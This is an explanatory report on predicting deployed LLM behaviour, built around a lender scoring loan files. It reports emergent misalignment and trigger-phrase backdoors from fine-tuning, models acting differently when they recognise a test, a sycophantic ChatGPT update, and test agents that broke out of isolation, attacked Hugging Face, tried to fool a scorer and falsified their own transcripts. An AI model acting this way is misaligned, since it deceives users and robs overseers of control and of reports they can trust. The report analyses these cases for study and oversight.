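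This comes closest to the third target, the output on a single input, but it predicts only whether the output will be correct. The lender could use such a forecast to send difficult files to an employee, provided it had past files with known correct readings. The forecast would cover the reading of bank statements but not the creditworthiness score, which has no known correct value.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

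Benchmarks and generated queries differ from what users actually send. Developers with a released model have a better source of test prompts in the conversations people are already having with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses these conversations. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another LLM grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave once released. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

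The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simplest test was to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual method, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

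The 12 out of 13 figure covers only rates that changed by that much, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. The 20 out of 27 figure is therefore closer to what a developer could expect when making the decision. Most of these cases also come from releases that the researchers analysed afterwards. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the results only for GPT-5.4, and even then they had improved the method after the model's release.

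Predicting the rate itself was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
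| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the second row was off by only 4%, even though the rate tripled. The worst forecast, in the last row, was off by a factor of 21. Over three releases, forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are always much more common than others. A tougher test is whether replay predicts better than assuming that nothing will change, and Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that it would. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66).

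To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Perfect replay would have reproduced the actual rates, but this replay didn't. Differences between the replay software and the live system, including the tools, explained most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences. In a separate experiment with coding agents, an LLM imitated tool responses. When it had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, it produced runs that another LLM could hardly tell from real ones.

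Changes in what users ask are harder to fix. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may account for part of this. Replay is also likely to miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, such as a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the check, both would miss any kind of misbehaviour it can't recognise.

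Still, this is the most direct attempt at the second target, the rate of a behaviour in real use, because it samples conversations close to those the model will have after release. Replayed conversations also look much less like tests to the model, which reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The results don't apply directly to the lender, because the study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software. But the lender could do the same on a small scale by running last year's applications through a new model before switching to it and counting how many cross the threshold of 60.

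Labs usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI notes in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outside researchers can thus make rough estimates without OpenAI's records, at least for ordinary chat.

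### Testing the forecaster

OpenAI chose the behaviours, made the forecasts and graded the results itself. Chan proposes a stricter arrangement, called a prediction evaluation, in which a regulator tests how well a developer understands its own model. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind. The developer receives a description of the new tests but can't run them, and has to predict whether the model will succeed at each one. If its predictions are no better than guessing, its other claims about the model deserve less trust. The regulator could then require more testing or closer monitoring, or withhold approval.

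Prediction evaluations have some difficulties. A developer that loses more by underestimating a danger than by overestimating it may predict the worst every time, so Chan suggests grading the reasoning along with the answers. If nobody can predict such results well, the exercise wouldn't separate careful developers from careless ones. A developer that is unsure about its model could instead run more tests without predicting anything, which would be enough if the extra tests resembled real use. A prediction evaluation is more useful when they don't, because it checks whether the developer can reason from the tests it has run to conditions it hasn't tried.

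## Experiments that change one condition and measure the change in behaviour

To use test results to predict how a model will behave in new conditions, a developer has to know which differences between the tests and those conditions change the model's behaviour. Researchers can find out by changing one thing, such as the load on a server or the wording of a letter, while keeping everything else fixed. They also need a control, a second run with nothing changed, because an LLM's output can vary even when the input doesn't change. Such experiments have isolated four causes of unpredictable behaviour: rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the wording and layout of the input, narrow training, and evaluation awareness.

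### Rounding and server load

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same file should then always produce the same text, but it often doesn't.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

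The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process requests from many customers together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor with two units that adds rows of four numbers. With one row, each unit adds half of it so that neither sits idle, and the processor then combines the two sums. With four rows, each unit adds whole rows from left to right. An applicant's file can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the server, even though those people's data don't enter the calculation.

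*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) disputes the explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time, although the threads run in parallel. The result changes when the batch size changes, which a customer cannot control.

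Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 answers were identical. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Batch-invariant kernels are slower, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in the number of tokens a server can produce per second.

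Such tiny errors can change the output only where two tokens have almost the same score. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, replicated the effect with a proper control. They ran a small Qwen model on each text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two runs alone always produced the same top token. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Calculating with more digits removed all the changes. If changes were independent, a 400-token answer would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one, so a small rate per token can still affect most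 long answers.

They also found that the effect can disappear by accident. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes they tried changed the scores. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 disturbed 53.5% of steps. A lender that tested only 512-token files would wrongly conclude that its system always gives the same result for the same file.

A model's text can change without its decision changing, which is the main objection to treating the problem as serious. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. An automatic grader flagged many changes, but Kadadekar read 63 of them and found that only 17 were real. The others were mostly refusals in different words. The corrected rate of changed decisions was about 0.16%. Kadadekar also reran 55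 prompts whose results had changed earlier. Of these, 22 changed again with standard kernels and none changed with batch-invariant kernels, which is good evidence that the order of addition was the cause.

Effects on accuracy also look smaller when we account for the size of the test. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems because that year's AIME had only 30. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a similar spread on a busy server, where one fixed prompt scored between 61.0% and 64.3%.

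Judgements like the lender's may be more fragile. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had LLMs evaluate the same material repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% of the time at zero. For GPT-4.1-mini the rates were 13.9% and 7.9%, so more than half of its inconsistency remained without random sampling. The paper gives rounding and batching as the likely reason, but outsiders can't check this on a commercial service. A lender that rents Claude Opus 5 can't set the temperature to zero, so ordinary sampling probably affects its applicants more than rounding does.

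Agents, which take many steps and use tools, have more opportunities to diverge between runs. *AgentReplay* (2026) gave an agent the same programming task 50 times at a temperature of zero. The standard deviation of its output length was 43% of the average. The software that runs the model can also affect results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four such programs on school mathematics and found that accuracy differed between them by 0.22 percentage points for one model and 4.55 for another.

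### Wording and layout

Even a different word or line break in a letter can change an LLM's answer, because the LLM has no separate step that extracts the facts and discards the style.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that prompt formatting can change a model's accuracy. The researchers changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so a developer couldn't look up the best one.

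*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the difference in scores between prompt templates came from the scoring method. For example, a program that looks for the letter "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong, even if the two mean the same. The paper tested seven LLMs with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When another LLM judged whether each answer was correct in substance, the differences between templates shrank considerably.

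This objection doesn't help the lender much, because its software acts on a numerical score. If a different layout moves the score from 61 to 57, the software refuses the applicant, and no grader can treat the two scores as equivalent.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, studied numerical scores of this kind. They invented 102 job candidates in 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé: a plain list, a wordier version, one written as paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI writing, and one slightly garbled, as when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small open models then scored each résumé separately, and the scores were compared between pairs of candidates. Changing the presentation changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons,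 depending on the model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B was best at recognising the stronger candidate, but its results still changed in 29.6% of comparisons.

These rates probably overstate how often a clearly better candidate loses. A fifth of the pairs were candidates of the same level, and a change from a tie to a one-point lead counted as a changed result. Chen and Xiao also report no control in which a model scored the same résumé twice, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with presentation. Still, in a breakdown for one of the models, garbled layout changed 47.2% of comparisons, more than any other problem, which should worry a lender that feeds scanned bank statements to a model.

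Decisions on loan applications show the same sensitivity, though the average effect is small. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, decide on about 2,200 applications and compared flawless English with English full of errors. Flawless English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points. In one pair with identical income, credit score and debts, the model approved only the version in flawless English.

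Another of its examples is less convincing. The model refuses an applicant who wants to borrow $73,937 for a holiday when the letter is casual, but approves the loan when the letter is formal. It is hard to change a letter's tone without changing its content, and only the formal letter mentions the applicant's family. The model may have responded to that rather than to the tone.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They were mainly looking for racial bias, so the applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable effect. But when a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on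 average, at least comparable to the largest effect of any group of names. The lender avoids this order effect by scoring each file separately.

They also reworded the instructions for some of the job applications. When they compared the same applications, the rewording shifted the difference in ratings between Black and white applicants by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. Their first comparison had shown a shift of 0.32 points, which seemed to reverse the difference, but the two groups in this part of the experiment had received different applications. The corrected result is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show whether rewording changed individual applicants' scores.

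A model that ignored presentation could still be a bad judge if it also ignored the facts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) removed required qualifications from résumés and checked whether the models detected the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 87% of cases and MiniMax-M3 in 26%. The lender would need two tests. Changing the style of the letter should not change the score, and removing six months of income should lower it.

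### Narrow training with broad effects

Deployers can often adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so training on one task can affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues found an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples was about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving advice that would harm the user. The original model gave no such answers.

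When the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code instead, the effect disappeared, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. It also disappeared when the training examples had the same flawed code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. The model seems to have learned something from the assistant deceiving an unsuspecting user, and a developer who checked only the code would miss that.

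Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the question contained the phrase. A tester who didn't know about the phrase would have found very little wrong.

Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without telling them which were real. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is probably the clearest example of an important behaviour that people who understood the training method well failed to predict.

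OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in 2025. They reported that fine-tuning of this kind strengthens an internal signal associated with morally dubious characters in the model's original training text. On this view, the model already contained such a character, and the flawed code made it more prominent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal signals in similar directions for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions, which would help explain why the effect spreads.

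Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal signals for each test question before the narrow training, and could predict from them how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds up, a deployer could find the most vulnerable topics before fine-tuning. The researchers also tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well but kept the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, so changing the schedule may not be an easy fix.

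Few organisations are likely to train a model on sabotaged code. The rate also varied widely between questions, and most answers remained normal. Even so, if our lender fine-tunes its model on 5,000 past decisions, it should afterwards test how the model handles complaints and general questions as well as loans.

### Recognising a test

Test prompts often look different from real ones. They may be unusually tidy, describe an unlikely dilemma or present several almost identical cases. A model that has learned these differences can behave differently in tests than in use. The test results will then be misleading, even if the tests cover the right subjects.

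Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, which included both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83. This is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be from a test than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.92.

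Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these signals in six models, and for each model the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models distinguish the two better, and that the improvement with size follows a fairly regular curve. Both results show that the signals contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it. A classifier may also be picking up differences in topic or style that have nothing to do with testing.

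Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI came closer to showing an effect on behaviour in September 2025. They read the chains of thought of OpenAI's models and measured how often the reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. In one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. They then altered the reasoning and measured covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it didn't. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the models' awareness of being tested instead of only observing it.

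The measured rate at which models recognise a test depends on how researchers ask. After each request, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models what they had been sent and asked what it was for. When the same application had appeared under four names that suggested different races, the models identified a fairness test 89% of the time in their own words and 100% of the time when choosing from a list.

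Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality. The models then mentioned fairness on their own in only 2% of cases, but still picked it from the list in 70%. They picked it in 74% of cases when the names contained no racial contrast, so seeing the list evidently led the models to choose fairness.

In the audit, the models always ranked candidates as equal when their applications were identical apart from the names. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings are not enough to show that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. Equal treatment is also the sensible response to equal applications. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because identical applications were also easy to recognise as a test.

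Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of evaluation awareness in their own models in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, such reports use different metrics, and some measure what a model represents internally while others measure what it writes or does. A lower percentage from one company therefore doesn't mean that its test results are more trustworthy. For the lender, replaying real past applications would make its model less likely to recognise a test.

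### How often the condition occurs

A controlled experiment can show whether a condition changes behaviour and by how much, but not how often the condition arises in deployment, because the experimenter has usually fixed its frequency in advance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt on its own and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed only in a batch of eight, starting at token 58. The paper points out that this shows such a change is possible, not how often it happens. One changed answer out of four doesn't mean that a quarter of a company's answers will change, since nobody knows how often its requests will arrive in a batch of eight.

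The same gap can affect very different numbers of applicants, depending on how many write letters with errors. Suppose that errors in the covering letter lower the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, as they did for Gemma. If 1% of the 40,000 applicants write such letters, about 14 people a year lose a loan because of their English. If 30% do, the number is about 420. The experiment doesn't measure how common such letters are, so the lender can only find out by checking the ones it receives.

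It is hard to estimate even roughly how often emergent misalignment occurs in deployment. The 20% figure is for a model that researchers deliberately trained on flawed code and then asked questions chosen to bring out the behaviour. Researchers cannot learn by varying prompts in a laboratory how many companies have fine-tuned a model on data with similar flaws, or what those companies' customers ask it.

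## Records from deployed systems

Logs of real use contain information that laboratory experiments can't provide, such as how often each condition arises. Companies keep most of these logs private, so outsiders usually learn what they contain only when a company publishes an account after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of a ChatGPT update that flattered users and of test agents that broke into another company's systems.

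### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it. But the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published within days.

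OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing the update. Results from offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

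Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

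The A/B test took its inputs from real users, which avoided the sampling problem that limits most tests, but it failed because of what it measured. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in human evaluators to make answers look better without improving them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. If that signal trained the model to please people at their expense, the result would probably have looked like a success in a test that used the same ratings.

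OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) had called that account "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. In the longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

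This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. We therefore can't tell how much the new reward signal contributed. The explanation is also about the model's general tendency, so someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged to quit a job couldn't use it to learn which part of the conversation produced that advice.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. Its later replay method can estimate how often a behaviour will occur, but only for behaviours someone has thought to look for.

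### Agents that escaped a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can develop working attacks on vulnerable software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although the agents weren't serving customers, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which were in real use, between 11 and 13 July.

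OpenAI's technical report, published in August, attributes the attack to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI could have known about each of these factors beforehand. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Agents had also left each other messages during training in May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed.

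More warnings came in the weeks before the attack. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. It made repairs and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered.

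Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these alerts as missed warnings, which seems fair. But important alerts are easier to pick out afterwards, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, unusual activity inside OpenAI's network set off another alert, and staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.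 However, OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so its success on this case is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

### Reconstructing the agents' motives

OpenAI asked two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and transcripts of about 1,300 agents. The transcripts included the full chains of thought, so the investigators could often read an agent's reasoning when it sent a message.

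To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

They didn't have nearly as much data at first, and their conclusions changed as OpenAI provided more:

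| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions, because the investigators didn't know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | About 285, with roughly 30% of the agents' activity | A better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Most messages traced to their authors, and evidence that some agents had altered their own transcripts |

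OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. A report based only on those would have missed most of the activity, including the alterations.

The investigators and OpenAI explain the agents' behavior differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had reported the same in July, drawing on Hugging Face's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

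The investigators used an LLM to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 got both labels. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent might seek another agent's records for either reason. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about emphasis.

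The chains of thought also showed a mistake that would have been hard to infer from the agents' actions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did afterwards was an attempt to fool this check, but OpenAI wasn't using one, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

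Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. These accounts come from the agents' written chains of thought, which may not reflect what actually drove their behaviour.

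Records that the agents could change are also harder to trust. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the investigators' transcripts and those logs came from different places, but the two reports don't settle whether they did.

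The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. In the investigation, the model made several errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators spot-checked its work but say they probably missed other errors.

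The investigators also couldn't rerun the agents without the impossible tasks or the message board to test whether they would still attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that powered about 95% of them. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what, or how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

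### When a hosted model changes

The April 2025 update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. Someone who recorded only that an answer came from GPT-4o couldn't tell later which version produced it.

The best-known early study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. In the first version of the paper, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

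The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model that had only switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost a skill. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added an equal number of non-primes, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. A drop in a score shows that behaviour has changed, but finding out whether the model has become less capable takes a closer look. For a customer whose software expects a fixed format, a few extra marks in the output can be as disruptive as a loss of capability.

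OpenAI's replay study, which has more recent measurements of ChatGPT, shows that one update can make a service better in some respects and worse in others. With the change to GPT-5.4, misstated or invented tool results became more common, and help with violent wrongdoing became less common.

A service's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

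The lender could watch for such changes by scoring the same 500 past applications every month. In the first month, it would need to score them twice on the same day to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If 10 applications cross the threshold score of 60 between those two runs and 60 applications cross it the next month, the service has probably changed. This wouldn't detect a change in the applications the lender receives, so it would also have to check recent ones.

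### From incidents to rates

The public probably knows about the attack on Hugging Face because the victim was another company, which announced it. Without that announcement, the agents' earlier break-in at OpenAI's internal service might have stayed private. The sycophantic update was hard to miss because so many people used it. Published incidents are therefore a poor sample of failures, and probably under-represent those that affect few people or that nobody recognises.

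Companies also control most of what outsiders learn about an incident. OpenAI wrote both accounts of the GPT-4o update. In the Hugging Face case, it set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, and could remove any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but almost all of their data were from 7 July or later. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text.

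The investigators were also not asked to examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover this and to examine whether a developer's fixes address the cause. For now, the evidence comes from OpenAI, which reviewed old training records and found that cheating had become more common during training and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for it.

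Even a complete account of an incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because calculating that also requires the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI didn't publish how many GPT-4o replies were sycophantic. For the ExploitGym runs, it disclosed only that there were at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, 1.4% joined the attack.

That average would mislead anyway, because the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in. Testing one agent at a time could have produced a very low rate and missed this effect. The rate for customers is probably much lower, since OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production instructions and software can reduce such break-ins by a factor of more than 100.

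The lender faces the same problem with its false gambling debts. There are about 20 a year, but few applicants will learn why they were refused. If one in ten of those affected finds out and complains, the lender will hear of two cases among 40,000 applications. To estimate the real rate, it would have to check a random sample of all its files. It would need a sample of about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

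## Statutes, rulings and guidance on explaining a decision to the person affected

A refused applicant can't learn what happened to their own file from a failure rate of one in 2,000. In the European Union, they can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and newer rules on consumer credit and AI add to this right. The most important rulings are about conventional credit scores, so applying them to a score from an LLM takes some interpretation.

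### When the lender may automate a refusal

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the lender's system falls under Article 22.

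The lender cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by splitting the work between a company that scores and another that decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The Court was concerned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

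The recital that the CJEU (2023) quotes in that judgment covers accuracy as well as explanation. It calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, and for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors. A lender that had never tried to estimate how often its LLM misreads a bank statement would struggle to show that it had taken the recital seriously.

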